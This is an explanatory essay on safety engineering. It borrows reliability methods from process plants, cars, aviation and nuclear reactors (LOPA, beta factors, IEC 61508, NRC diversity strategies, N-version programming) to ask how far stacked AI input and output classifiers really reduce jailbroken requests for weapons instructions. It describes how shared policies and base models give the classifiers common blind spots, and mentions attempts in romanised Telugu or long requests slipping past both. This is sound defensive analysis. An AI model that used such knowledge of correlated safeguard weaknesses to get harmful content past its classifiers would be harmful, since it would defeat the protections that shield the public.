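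Approach B allows a second credit because most loop failures start in the sensor or the final element, which the two loops need not share. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* (2024) reports that, in industry experience, a logic solver fails at least a hundred times less often than those parts, so it still works in 99 of 100 loop failures.

Suppose each loop fails on 10% of demands and the logic solver is responsible for one in a hundred of those failures. The logic solver then fails 0.1% of the time and the rest of each loop about 9.9%. Both loops fail if the logic solver fails, or if it works and both of the separate parts fail:

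0.001 + 0.999 × 0.099² ≈ 0.011

The result, 1.1%, is so close to the 1% for independent loops that the difference doesn't matter in a method that counts in factors of ten. With a third loop, the joint failure probability would be about 0.2%, twice the 0.1% for three independent loops, and half of it would come from the logic solver. Marszal did more detailed calculations and similarly concluded that two loops that share only a processor can achieve a combined factor of 100, but that sharing it rules out a factor of 1,000.

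Approach B requires each loop to have its own sensor and final element, and neither can be a device whose failure started the accident. Because input and output cards can fail more often than the logic solver, the loops also need separate cards unless performance data justify sharing them. The plant must restrict who can reprogram the system or bypass its alarms, and the analysts must be experienced and have records showing that the logic solver is reliable. Even then, they may credit at most two loops, or one if the control system's own failure started the accident.

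The argument for Approach B holds only if the shared part fails much less often than the separate parts. Two classifiers fine-tuned from one base model may not meet this condition. If each missed 10% of attempts and weaknesses in the base model caused half of those misses, the pair would resemble King's two cooling responses, with a joint miss rate of about 5.3%.

### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, comes close to Approach B. Marszal, who has worked on a related American standards committee since 1994, explains the relevant clauses in his podcast. Clause 9.3.2 limits the credit for one control-system layer to a factor of ten. Clause 9.3.4 allows two such layers, or only one if a control-system failure started the accident.

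Which of the heater's two responses can be credited therefore depends on what starts the accident. Both can if a pump fails, but only one can if the flow control loop fails. That one would probably have to be the alarm, because the burner response uses the same flow sensor as the failed loop.

Clause 9.3.5 requires the layers to be separate enough that any shared components don't compromise the risk reduction claimed for each. A note to the clause rules out counting a backup controller as independent of the primary one, because they share firmware and diagnostics. If the diagnostics don't detect a fault in the primary controller, the backup never takes over.

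Experts disagree about how much separation this requires. Marszal would let two loops share a processor but nothing else. Bridges and colleagues also require separate processor cards, so the loops could share only the backplane, the board the cards plug into. Clause 9.3.5 allows both readings because it prescribes a result rather than a particular list of parts. The originators seem to have become stricter, since *More Issues with LOPA* (Dowell and Bridges, 2015) had only referred analysts to the conditions for Approach B.

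Clause 9.4 applies more broadly, to every protection layer, including those outside the control system. Engineers must assess whether common cause and other dependent failures are sufficiently unlikely, given the reliability the layers need. Under clause 9.4.2, the assessment must consider the layers' independence, diversity and physical separation, as well as common cause failures between the layers or between them and the control system.

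These are separate items because a design can do well on one and badly on another. Two flow sensors may have separate connections to a pipe, but the fluid can plug both. A note to the clause describes different kinds of device failing together, when the process material plugs both a relief valve and the safety system's sensors. Separation and diversity also do little good if one switch can bypass both layers, which is why the notes mention shared bypasses and networks. Marszal recommends checking all this during the LOPA study or in a review soon afterwards, when a small group of instrument specialists rechecks every credited layer and the events that could start each accident.

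### When layers are almost independent

*Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) calls layers "almost" independent if they are separate except that they share electricity or cooling water, have a few components in common, or are located where one fire could disable them all. An analyst using LOPA can give such layers a single credit together. According to Bridges and colleagues, claiming more requires an event tree or a fault tree, because LOPA is not valid for dependent layers.

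A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to the component failures that could produce it. Each component's failure appears as a single event even if several layers depend on that component, so the tree doesn't count a shared part as two independent ones. The analyst then finds the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident. For the two heater responses, one cut set is the failure of the shared logic solver alone, and the others each pair a failure in one response with a failure in the other. Adding the probabilities of all the cut sets gives about the same 1.1% as before.

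The tree shows that a shared part has to be reliable enough to support the combined risk reduction claimed for the layers. King gives the example of two safety functions with their own sensors and valves, for which a combined risk reduction factor of 200 is claimed. They may share a logic solver if its design is suitable for a single function with that same factor. A logic solver good enough for only a factor of ten would undermine both functions.

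*Analysis of a Complex Protection Scheme with Component Sharing between Protection Layers* (2018) describes using LOPA to identify the shared components and then modelling them in detail with a fault tree, which often reduces the overall cost of protection. King recommends that anyone leading a LOPA team have experience with fault trees, mainly so that they can recognise when a scenario is too complex for LOPA.

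But a fault tree includes only the dependencies its builders thought of. Dowell and Bridges note that every layer in a plant relies on the same management, so if maintenance is poor, the estimated failure probabilities are likely to be too low for all the layers. They compare this with nuclear power, where detailed models put the risk of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor per year. They count about 9,000 reactor-years of operation by 2015, which implies 0.009 expected meltdowns, and at least five actual ones. Overlooked dependence may not explain all of that gap, but the comparison is a good reason to distrust a very small probability obtained by multiplying many larger ones.

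### The beta factor

To allow for common causes of failure that they expect but can't list, engineers usually use the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed fraction of each channel's failures will also affect the redundant channels. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes the model as widely used.

Take two channels that each fail on demand with probability p. The model divides p into two parts. A common cause accounts for βp, and the remaining (1 − β)p consists of failures that each channel suffers independently. Both channels fail if the common cause occurs, which has probability βp, or if each fails for its own reasons, which has probability (1 − β)p × (1 − β)p. Ignoring the small chance that both happen on the same demand,

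joint failure probability ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, independent failures contribute 0.09² = 0.0081 to the probability that both channels fail, and common-cause failures contribute 0.01. The total is about 1.8%, whereas multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would give 1%. Common causes account for more than half of the joint failures, even though they account for only a tenth of each channel's failures.

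The earlier romanised Telugu example fits the same model with β = 0.2, because the shared cause accounted for 2 of the 10 percentage points in each classifier's miss rate. When failures are rare, β is also close to the error correlation φ, which is 0.09 in the calculation above.

Dividing p by the joint failure probability shows how much the second channel reduces failures.

| Beta | Reduction from the second channel, if each fails 10% of the time | Reduction from the second channel, if each fails 1% of the time |
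|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 9.3 | 50 |
| 5% | 7.1 | 17 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 4.8 |

However reliable the channels are, the second one reduces failures by at most a factor of 1/β. If β is 10%, the reduction is less than a factor of ten, which is less than a full credit.

The formulas in IEC 61508-6, part of the general standard on electronic safety systems, also add an independent term and a common-cause term, but they include repair times and the interval between tests. In the 61508 Association's worked example, either of two shutdown valves can stop the accident, and engineers test the pair once a year. The calculated share of demands on which the pair fails is about 0.105% with a beta of 10% and about 0.012% with a beta of zero, so roughly nine-tenths of the pair's failure probability comes from the common cause.

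### Where the value of beta comes from

Annex D of IEC 61508-6 provides a scoring method for choosing beta. An engineer goes through a checklist of measures against common cause failure and adds up the points for those the design includes. The measures include keeping the channels' cables apart, using sensors that work on different physical principles, having different people maintain the channels, protecting the equipment from its environment, analysing past failures, and training staff to understand common causes. A higher total gives a lower beta, which ranges from 0.5% to 5% for logic solvers and from 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements.

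These values apply to two channels where either one is sufficient, and the annex has multipliers for other arrangements. In the 61508 Association's example, a system that needs two of three pressure sensors to work gets 1.5 times the basic beta. The association complains that engineers typically skip the evaluation and use the most conservative values.

Even the most conservative values may be too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and suggested betas between 11% and 20% for valves, detectors and other field equipment. A handbook published two years earlier had used 5% to 7%. Earlier estimates had rested mainly on expert judgement and nuclear data. All the new values exceed the 10% that Annex D assigns to the worst-scoring sensors and valves. If two channels each fail 10% of the time, increasing beta from 5% to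 20% raises the probability that both fail from 1.4% to 2.6%.

The comparison is inexact because Hauge and colleagues counted common cause failures among similar devices anywhere on an installation, including devices that didn't back each other up. Results also varied widely between installations, and some installations had no common cause failures for certain types of equipment. Beta therefore depends on the site and its practices as well as the equipment.

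Hauge and colleagues explain common cause failures by distinguishing the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor that spreads it. A technician's calibration error is a root cause. It disables every level sensor on a tank only if the same technician calibrates them all, which is the coupling factor. Better training would make the error less likely, and assigning different technicians would make it less likely to affect every sensor. Similarly, a gap in a classifier's policy text is a root cause, and training every classifier in the stack on that text is a coupling factor.

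They also caution against using beta for a shared part that an engineer can identify. On one installation, several shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire, which looked like a common cause failure. It turned out that the valves all got their power from one hydraulic unit, which probably had air in its lines after an overhaul. Such a unit should ideally be a separate component in the reliability model, with beta covering only the dependencies that nobody has identified.

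Annex D has a narrower scope than the field study, which also counted failures that began with errors in design or maintenance. The annex estimates common cause failures associated with random hardware failures, which come from wear, heat or vibration. IEC 61508 uses other requirements to control design faults and software errors. Separate cables and staggered maintenance would not help against a jailbreak that two classifiers both miss because of their training, so a beta for classifiers would have to come from their test results.

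## What diversity do functional-safety standards ask for when failures come from design?

Most misses in a classifier stack come from how the developers wrote the policy, made the training data and trained the classifiers. Engineers call a failure that comes from design a "systematic failure".

Functional-safety standards cover control equipment that has to work for a plant or vehicle to be safe. According to the definition that Kenexis' *Systematic Safety Integrity* quotes from these standards, a systematic failure comes from an existing fault, occurs consistently under particular conditions, and stops only when somebody changes the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation. The usual example is a software bug, which every copy of the program contains.

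### Why a second copy adds nothing

If a relief valve sticks at random on 1% of demands, a second valve of the same model will usually open when the first one sticks. But two copies of a program that mishandles negative temperatures will both mishandle them. The chip maker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* notes that, for this reason, basic redundancy cannot prevent systematic failures.

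The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has examined this problem in the digital systems that shut down reactors. *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NRC, 2010) explains that a common cause failure requires both a fault present in several elements and a condition that triggers it in more than one of them at once. In a classifier stack, the fault might be a policy text that omits a dangerous chemical, and the trigger might be a request about that chemical. The fault can go unnoticed until such a request arrives.

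A classifier's miss fits the definition well. If the classifier scores a disguised request just below the threshold, it will pass that request every time until the developer retrains it or moves the threshold. An output classifier may catch a second attempt, but only because the model has written a different answer.

A classifier's response to each request is fixed, so its miss rate reflects uncertainty about which request will arrive. A 10% miss rate means that a tenth of the attempts in the test set hit one of the classifier's weaknesses. The rate therefore depends on the test set as well as the classifier, whereas a valve's failure rate depends far less on who needs the valve to open.

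Functional-safety standards also fit classifiers imperfectly because a classifier that misses 10% of attempts may have no bug and may perform exactly as its developer expected. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), part 9 of the standard ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning equipment but not the equipment's nominal performance. Car makers handle hazards from a system that works as built but not well enough separately, under the safety of the intended functionality. Many classifier misses belong in that category. They still recur on the same input and in every copy of the classifier, so the question of what a second, different classifier adds still applies.

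### One step up in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the general standard, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function may fail on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands, and each level up to SIL 4 lowers that range tenfold. Engineers can calculate whether random hardware failures are rare enough to meet the target, but not whether systematic failures are, so the standard grades the confidence that a manufacturer has avoided or controlled them. This grade, systematic capability, runs from SC 1 to SC 4, matching the four SILs. A manufacturer usually earns it by following a prescribed development process, which becomes more demanding at each level, or by showing that a device has performed reliably in use.

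Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, summarises the rule for redundant elements in part 2 of the standard. If the elements are sufficiently independent, the combination gets a systematic capability (SC) one level above the lowest among them. Two SC 2 sensors can thus count as SC 3, and using three or ten gives the same result. Pairing an SC 1 element with an SC 2 element gives SC 2, the same as the SC 2 element alone. Microchip's *Rationale* adds that a designer may use an element this way only once, so combining two such pairs cannot raise the level again.

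The hardware rule gives more credit for redundancy than the rule for systematic capability. In one of Reeve's examples, three redundant elements have hardware ratings of SIL 2, SIL 1 and SIL 2, and systematic capabilities of SC 2, SC 2 and SC 3. The system can survive two hardware failures, which raises the best hardware rating by two steps, to SIL 4. Systematic capability rises by only one step from its lowest value, to SC 3. The third element therefore adds credit against random failures but not against design faults. The designer may claim only the lower result, SIL 3.

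Systematic capability measures confidence in a development process, so it doesn't translate directly into a miss rate. But suppose a developer borrowed the rule and allowed at most one extra factor of ten for any number of diverse classifiers. For three classifiers that each miss 10% of attempts, the developer could then claim a joint miss rate of 1%, compared with 0.1% from multiplying their miss rates. For two that each miss 1%, the developer could claim 0.1%, compared with 0.01%.

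Even a factor of ten could be too optimistic, because it means that the second classifier misses only 10% of what the first one misses. With the error correlation of 0.43 that Yang found, it would miss more than 40%, and the joint miss rate would be more than four times the claimed one. The step in IEC 61508 is small, but it still depends on the elements being sufficiently independent.

### What counts as sufficient independence

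Under the standard, the designer must justify independence with a common cause failure analysis, and the higher the safety integrity level, the stronger the justification has to be. Kenexis quotes a note that lists possible approaches:

- functional diversity, meaning different approaches to the same result
- diverse technologies, meaning different types of equipment
- no common parts, services or support systems whose failure could disable everything
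- no common procedures for operation, maintenance or testing

The note concerns hardware, and no item in it closely matches a shared policy text or training set. The nearest is the item on common parts and services. If that item covers policy texts, the one shared by Anthropic's original input and output classifiers would count against their independence.

The rule applies where a systematic fault in one element causes a failure only in combination with a second systematic fault in another. Squair (2013), in *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*, asked on an engineers' mailing list whether the parallel clause in IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, implied that the second fault was independent, and thought it made little sense otherwise. If two classifiers inherit the same omission from one policy, there are nominally two faults, but both come from one mistake and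 one request can trigger both.

Practitioners also disagree about how much diversity achieves. Kenexis rejects the argument, which it attributes to experts with a vendor's bias, that systematic failures are unlikely once a design uses diverse devices. It prefers rigorous checking, simple designs and clear separation, and notes that IEC 61511 favours qualitative judgement for these failures. Diversity can't correct a mistake in a specification that every device follows.

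The draft of the new edition of IEC 61508-2 (IEC, 2025) adds a mandatory annex on common cause failure analysis, including a list of events that can start such failures. The final vote is due to close on 13 November 2026, according to a listing for the IEC (2026) text, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### Splitting a requirement in ISO 26262

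Car makers use four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the least demanding, to D. While IEC 61508 lets designers claim more for a pair of independent elements than for either alone, ISO 26262-9 lets each element in the pair meet a less demanding requirement. For example, a designer can split one ASIL D requirement into two redundant ASIL B requirements, or into an ASIL C and an ASIL A requirement. Microchip's *System Design Approach* compares this technique, called decomposition, with the combination rule in IEC 61508.

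A designer must first show that the elements are sufficiently independent. exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* describes the required analysis of dependent failures as a search for a single event or cause that could violate the safety goal through elements meant to be independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that if the elements are not sufficiently independent, each redundant requirement keeps the original level.

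Suppose an AI developer applied this to a requirement, rated D, that no instructions for making a certain nerve agent reach a user. The developer might assign a B requirement to the input classifier and another to the output classifier. If an analyst then found that both classifiers came from one policy text and one base model, the developer could remove these shared causes of failure, perhaps by having another team write a second policy and train the output classifier from another model. Otherwise, each classifier would have to meet the D requirement alone, even if the developer still ran both.

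*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), a conference paper by people who took part in developing the standard, warns that the use of decomposition has not always followed the standard's intent. The method addresses systematic failures, so splitting a requirement was not meant to relax the targets for random hardware failures. The analysis also does not produce a probability that two elements fail together. *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* notes that the standard's analysis of systematic failures does not consider how likely they are.

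ISO marked part 9 for revision in July 2024 and registered a project for a new edition that October. The 2018 text applies for now.

### Aviation and the limits of a claim

DO-178C, the main guidance for certifying airborne software, is more cautious about software diversity. It describes dissimilar versions as programs that provide the same function in ways that may avoid some shared errors. But the degree of dissimilarity, and so of protection, usually can't be measured. Dissimilar versions therefore normally serve as additional protection after the software has met its verification objectives. A classifier developer who followed this approach would keep the second classifier but claim no risk reduction from it until somebody had measured its effect.

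Under the *Safety Assessment Principles* of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, an operator should generally claim no better than one failure in 100,000 demands for a system exposed to common cause failure. The regulator expects weaker claims, such as one in 10,000 or one in 1,000, for complex or novel systems. If an operator installs four channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, multiplying the four probabilities gives one joint failure in a trillion demands, but the operator can still claim only one in 100,000 at best.

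Unlike the one-step rule, such a limit applies to the final reliability figure, however the engineer arrived at it. It also reflects the regulator's doubt that anyone can show a single system to be more reliable than the limit. Language-model classifiers are complex and novel by any reasonable standard, so the same logic would allow only one of the weaker reliability claims for them. The nuclear figures can't settle what their limit should be, because those figures rest on experience with reactor equipment.

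### Assume that similar parts fail together

The NRC's basic assessment does not require a joint probability. An analyst divides the control and protection systems into blocks, such as computers or networks, and groups those similar enough to share a failure. Blocks count as identical unless the likelihood of a common cause failure is acceptably low. For each group, the analyst assumes that all the blocks fail at once and works out what would happen to the plant in each accident that the safety analysis covers.

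If the plant would exceed the limits set for the accident, it needs a different way to perform the same function or an equivalent one, with a documented reason to think that the same cause is unlikely to defeat this backup. The backup need not be a safety-grade system if its quality is sufficient. The NRC regards these events as beyond the normal design basis, so analysts may use best estimates of the plant's response rather than the worst-case assumptions required for single failures.

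The NRC takes this approach because developers can't normally prove that software has no errors, and redundant channels often run identical copies of it. The report also states that multiplying the failure probabilities of such blocks does not give the failure probability of the system.

Anthropic's original classifiers would form one group, since they shared a policy, a data process and a base model. An analyst would assume that both miss an attempt and ask what else could prevent the harm. The model might refuse, offline monitoring might find the exchange later, or access controls might have kept the user out. If none of these would act in time, the developer needs a different safeguard. This analysis doesn't require an estimate of phi, which helps a lot when nobody has measured it. But it depends heavily on the grouping, because an analyst who wrongly decided that two classifiers were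 diverse would never examine what happens when both miss.

### Seven kinds of diversity

The NRC's report addresses how much diversity is enough once an analyst has found that a plant needs more. The NRC published it because an earlier guide had listed types of diversity without specifying which combinations were acceptable. Plant operators applying the earlier guide had generally concluded that they could claim only human diversity, such as using different design teams, without much regulatory uncertainty.

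The report describes seven attributes of diversity and ranks several differences under each by effectiveness. For each attribute, the table lists the most effective differences, a classifier counterpart, and a judgement on an input and an output classifier trained like Anthropic's original pair.

| Attribute | Differences the NRC ranks highest | Classifier counterpart | Does the pair have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
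| Signal | Different quantities measured through different physical effects | What the classifier reads: request, answer or activations | Yes, although both read text |
| Logic | Different algorithms and program structure, then different timing | Fixed rules or a learned model; when it gives a score | Partly: both are learned, but one scores the answer at every token |
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | A language model or some other kind of detector | No: both are fine-tuned language models |
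| Equipment manufacturer | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs | The company and base model behind each classifier | No: one company and one base model |
| Logic processing equipment | Different processor architectures | The chips and serving software | Unknown, and of little relevance to misses |
| Life cycle | Different companies, then different management teams | The policy, training data, labels and staff | No: one policy, one data process and overlapping staff |
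| Function | Different underlying mechanisms, then different purposes | Looking for harmful content, for jailbreaks, or for suspicious accounts | Partly: one judges what the user seeks, the other what the model provides |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake because the attributes protect against different things. Some reduce the chance that designers introduce the same fault twice, while others reduce the chance that one event triggers a fault in two places. The NRC links life-cycle diversity with sources of error during development, and signal diversity mainly with differences in what the systems are required to detect and in the inputs they process.

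The input and output classifiers have strong signal diversity but weak life-cycle diversity. Signal diversity helps when a jailbreak disguises the request but not the answer. It gives little protection when the policy omits a chemical, because both classifiers have the same fault and both texts trigger it.

A probe would add another kind of signal diversity because it reads the guarded model's activations, and it would also use a simpler calculation. But Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on another classifier's scores, which counts against its life-cycle diversity. A classifier from another company could make the pair more diverse in manufacturer and life cycle while reading the same text. Auditors need to check each attribute separately, since "two diverse classifiers" could describe either arrangement.

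The NRC groups combinations of attributes into three strategies by how much the technologies differ. Strategy A uses fundamentally different technologies, such as analogue and digital equipment. Strategy B uses distinct approaches within digital technology, such as an ordinary microprocessor and a field-programmable gate array (a chip whose circuits the designer configures). Strategy C uses variations on one approach, such as two makes of microprocessor.

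For a classifier stack, the nearest equivalent of Strategy A might be a language-model classifier combined with a safeguard that doesn't interpret the text, such as restricting a capability to vetted users. A text classifier and a probe resemble Strategy B, and two language-model classifiers from different companies resemble Strategy C. This comparison helps show how little technological diversity a stack of language models has, even when the models come from several companies. It can't show that a probe and a text classifier make fewer joint errors than two text classifiers, because that depends on what each has learned.

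Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Analysis of Various Design Architectures for High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, call diversity the primary means of dealing with common cause failures in digital reactor systems, but warn that it makes systems more complex and may not cover every source of systematic failure. A developer who buys a second company's classifier has a second set of thresholds, updates and serving software to maintain, any of which can fail.

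### Guidance on AI components

Standards bodies have begun to adapt these ideas to machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI systems, discusses redundancy, ensembles of models and diversity as ways to control failures in an AI component. It also discusses a supervisory function that keeps the component's behaviour within fixed limits. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, which has a part devoted to requirements.

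ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses when a document is needed before a full standard is ready. It covers architectural measures as well as data and the development process. If a developer chooses diversity as a measure for a stack of classifiers, though, the hard part is showing that two learned models will fail on different inputs.

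*ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* considers the whole chain from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) through perception algorithms to driving decisions. It proposes extending the analysis of dependent failures to technological shortcomings, so that engineers also look for conditions where several working components are inadequate together.

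Physical differences between a car's sensors help keep them from failing together. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar, and an engineer can explain why before any road test. Engineers can rarely make such a clear physical argument for text classifiers. Two classifiers from different companies may both have learned that harmful requests tend to contain certain words. A harmful request without those words could get past both, and no wiring diagram or design document would reveal the shared weakness.

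### Inspecting designs and testing classifiers

Functional-safety engineers inspect designs partly because they have no practical alternative. The NRC observes that reactors seldom need their safety systems to act, so operation provides few chances to see two of them fail together. In its draft for the new edition of part 2, the IEC acknowledges that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failure, but it still lets engineers claim that a safety function has achieved its target failure rate if they have met all the requirements.

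That bargain rests on the industry's practical experience with the required techniques. No comparable record links a checklist of differences between classifiers to how rarely they miss the same attempt. An auditor can confirm that two classifiers have different base models, policies and teams, but the classifiers may still miss many of the same attempts. Experiments with independently written software have shown that separate teams can produce programs that fail on the same inputs.

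Some nuclear researchers try to quantify inspection. Bao and colleagues analyse a reactor trip system with four redundant divisions, first with the same software in all four and then with one version in two divisions and a different version in the other two. They score shared features and defences, including the similarity of the inputs, the developers' understanding, safety culture and testing, and use the scores to estimate common cause failure parameters. The analysis is a demonstration based on limited design information and test data. A similar score for classifiers would help compare designs, but somebody would first have to check it against observed joint misses.

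The new IEC 61508-2 states in its scope that it sets no requirements for malevolent action, apart from the hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers to security standards instead. Unlike a reactor accident, a person who wants weapons instructions can search for an input that defeats both the main system and its backup. Even a sound argument that two design faults would rarely coincide by chance therefore covers only part of a classifier's task.

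Classifiers are easier to test for shared failures than reactor equipment, because a developer can run them on thousands of stored attempts and record which ones each misses. This test can reveal a difference between two pairs of classifiers that look equally diverse on inspection. As classifiers improve, though, joint misses become too rare to measure reliably, and developers have to rely more on the classifiers' design to argue that they are independent.

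## Why do separately built detectors miss the same cases?

Software engineers have tested whether separate teams make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a few mediocre programs can make a very reliable system, just as a few mediocre classifiers could make a strong barrier. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that people have started experimenting with it again because language models make extra versions easy to produce.

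### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a small anti-missile program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

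Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Given the programs' individual failure rates, we would expect only about 126 inputs with multiple failures if the programs failed independently. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

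Programs from different universities also failed together, so bad habits learned at one university cannot fully explain the shared failures. One Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that one Virginia program failed on, although the Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall. It would have been useless as a backup for that Virginia program. Another pair, also one from each university, failed together 15 times, close to the 11 expected if their failures were independent. Dependence therefore varied greatly from pair to pair.

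A veto stack of two classifiers resembles a pair of programs that succeeds if either program is correct. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. The published counts imply that an average pair would have failed together on 13 in a million, about 36 times as many as independence predicts. Adding a second program would therefore have reduced failures by a factor of 54, which is a large benefit but much smaller than the factor of about 1,900 expected from multiplying the failure rates.

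About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They measured the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at an end of the line and 180 degrees if it is between the other two, but forgot the 180-degree case. The specification did not cause the shared faults, and experience did little to prevent them, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

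Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of any problem are harder than others. In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. Another possibility was that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones.

### The dispute

The result was unwelcome because industry had already adopted N-version programming. The Airbus A310, for example, used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a prominent advocate of the method, and three of his former students criticised the experiment in a series of publications. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

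The critics argued that the students had worked casually, without the strict development rules that N-version programming requires. They thought 200 acceptance tests were too few and the program too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own UCLA experiment, which produced six versions of a flight-control program. Only one identical pair turned up among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

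Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that these programs failed less often than the programs in those UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also thought their short specification left more room for diversity because it gave only the results to compute, while UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms.

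Knight and Leveson's best argument was that the UCLA team had counted identical faults and never tested whether programs failed on the same inputs. In their own experiment at Virginia and Irvine, many of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. Classifiers with different weaknesses can also miss the same request. If one handles romanised Telugu badly and another handles very long requests badly, a long request in romanised Telugu may get past both.

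A NASA experiment later tested the objection about casual methods. Four universities produced 20 programs using a process close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. According to Knight and Leveson, this experiment also found that failures were not independent. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, says that the value of redundancy depends on how far design faults cause independent failures.

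The replication makes it hard to blame the original result on careless students. It doesn't show how strong the dependence would be in other software, and Knight and Leveson neither claimed that it did nor concluded that diversity is useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that systems of three versions from the 1986 experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some of these systems were worse than some single programs. It also describes an experiment with professional programmers in which a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures.

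Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high.

### Independent development does not give independent failures

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already formalized the suggestion that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. It models developing a version as drawing one program at random from the population of all programs that people might write to a given specification.

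For classifiers, the population is every classifier that a development process might produce. The difficulty of a harmful attempt x, written θ(x), is the probability that a classifier drawn from the population misses it. An attempt with a difficulty of 0.02 gets past one classifier in 50. The average miss rate p is the average difficulty over all the attempts that arrive:

p = E[θ]

Now suppose a second team develops another classifier by the same process, with no contact at all. On a particular attempt x, each classifier misses with probability θ(x). Since the teams worked independently, the probability that both miss is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². Averaging this over all attempts gives the joint miss rate:

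joint miss rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ) = p² + Var(θ)

The middle step rearranges the definition of variance, which is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The joint miss rate therefore equals the rate that multiplication predicts plus the variance of the difficulty. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every attempt is equally hard (leaving aside attempts that never arrive). Otherwise, even classifiers developed completely independently will on average miss the same attempts more often than multiplication predicts.

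Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time (the average of 0.4² and 0.6²) rather than 25%. The coins don't influence each other, but if one lands tails, that is a sign that the 60% condition probably holds, which makes the other more likely to land tails too. Similarly, a miss by one classifier is a sign that the attempt is probably hard.

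Comparing this formula with the earlier identity for two classifiers with the same miss rate gives an error correlation of φ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)). When the first classifier misses a case, the second also misses it with probability p + Var(θ)/p.

### When one attempt in ten is hard

Suppose that 90% of harmful attempts have a difficulty of 0.02 and the other 10% have a difficulty of 0.82. The second group might contain elaborate jailbreaks. The rates are then:

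one classifier: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10

two classifiers: 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 0.068

three classifiers: 0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³ ≈ 0.055

Multiplication would again give only 1% for two classifiers and 0.1% for three.

The first classifier catches nearly all the easy attempts, so the second receives a harder mix. Hard attempts make up 10% of all attempts but 82% of those the first classifier misses. The second classifier is as good as the first, but it misses 68% of this harder mix. After two classifiers, more than 99% of the remaining attempts are hard, and a third misses 82% of them. It would take 12 such classifiers to bring the joint miss rate below the 1% that two independent ones would achieve.

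The average miss rate doesn't determine the result. In each row of the following table, a single classifier misses 10% of attempts.

| Difficulty of the attempts | Two classifiers miss | Three classifiers miss | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Half 0.05, half 0.15 | 1.25% | 0.18% | 0.03 |
| 90% at 0.02, 10% at 0.82 | 6.8% | 5.5% | 0.64 |
| 90% at 0, 10% at 1 | 10% | 10% | 1 |

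In the second row, one group of attempts is three times as hard as the other, but multiplying the miss rates is still nearly right for two classifiers. Moderate variation in difficulty therefore causes little error at this miss rate. The large errors come from a minority of attempts that most classifiers miss.

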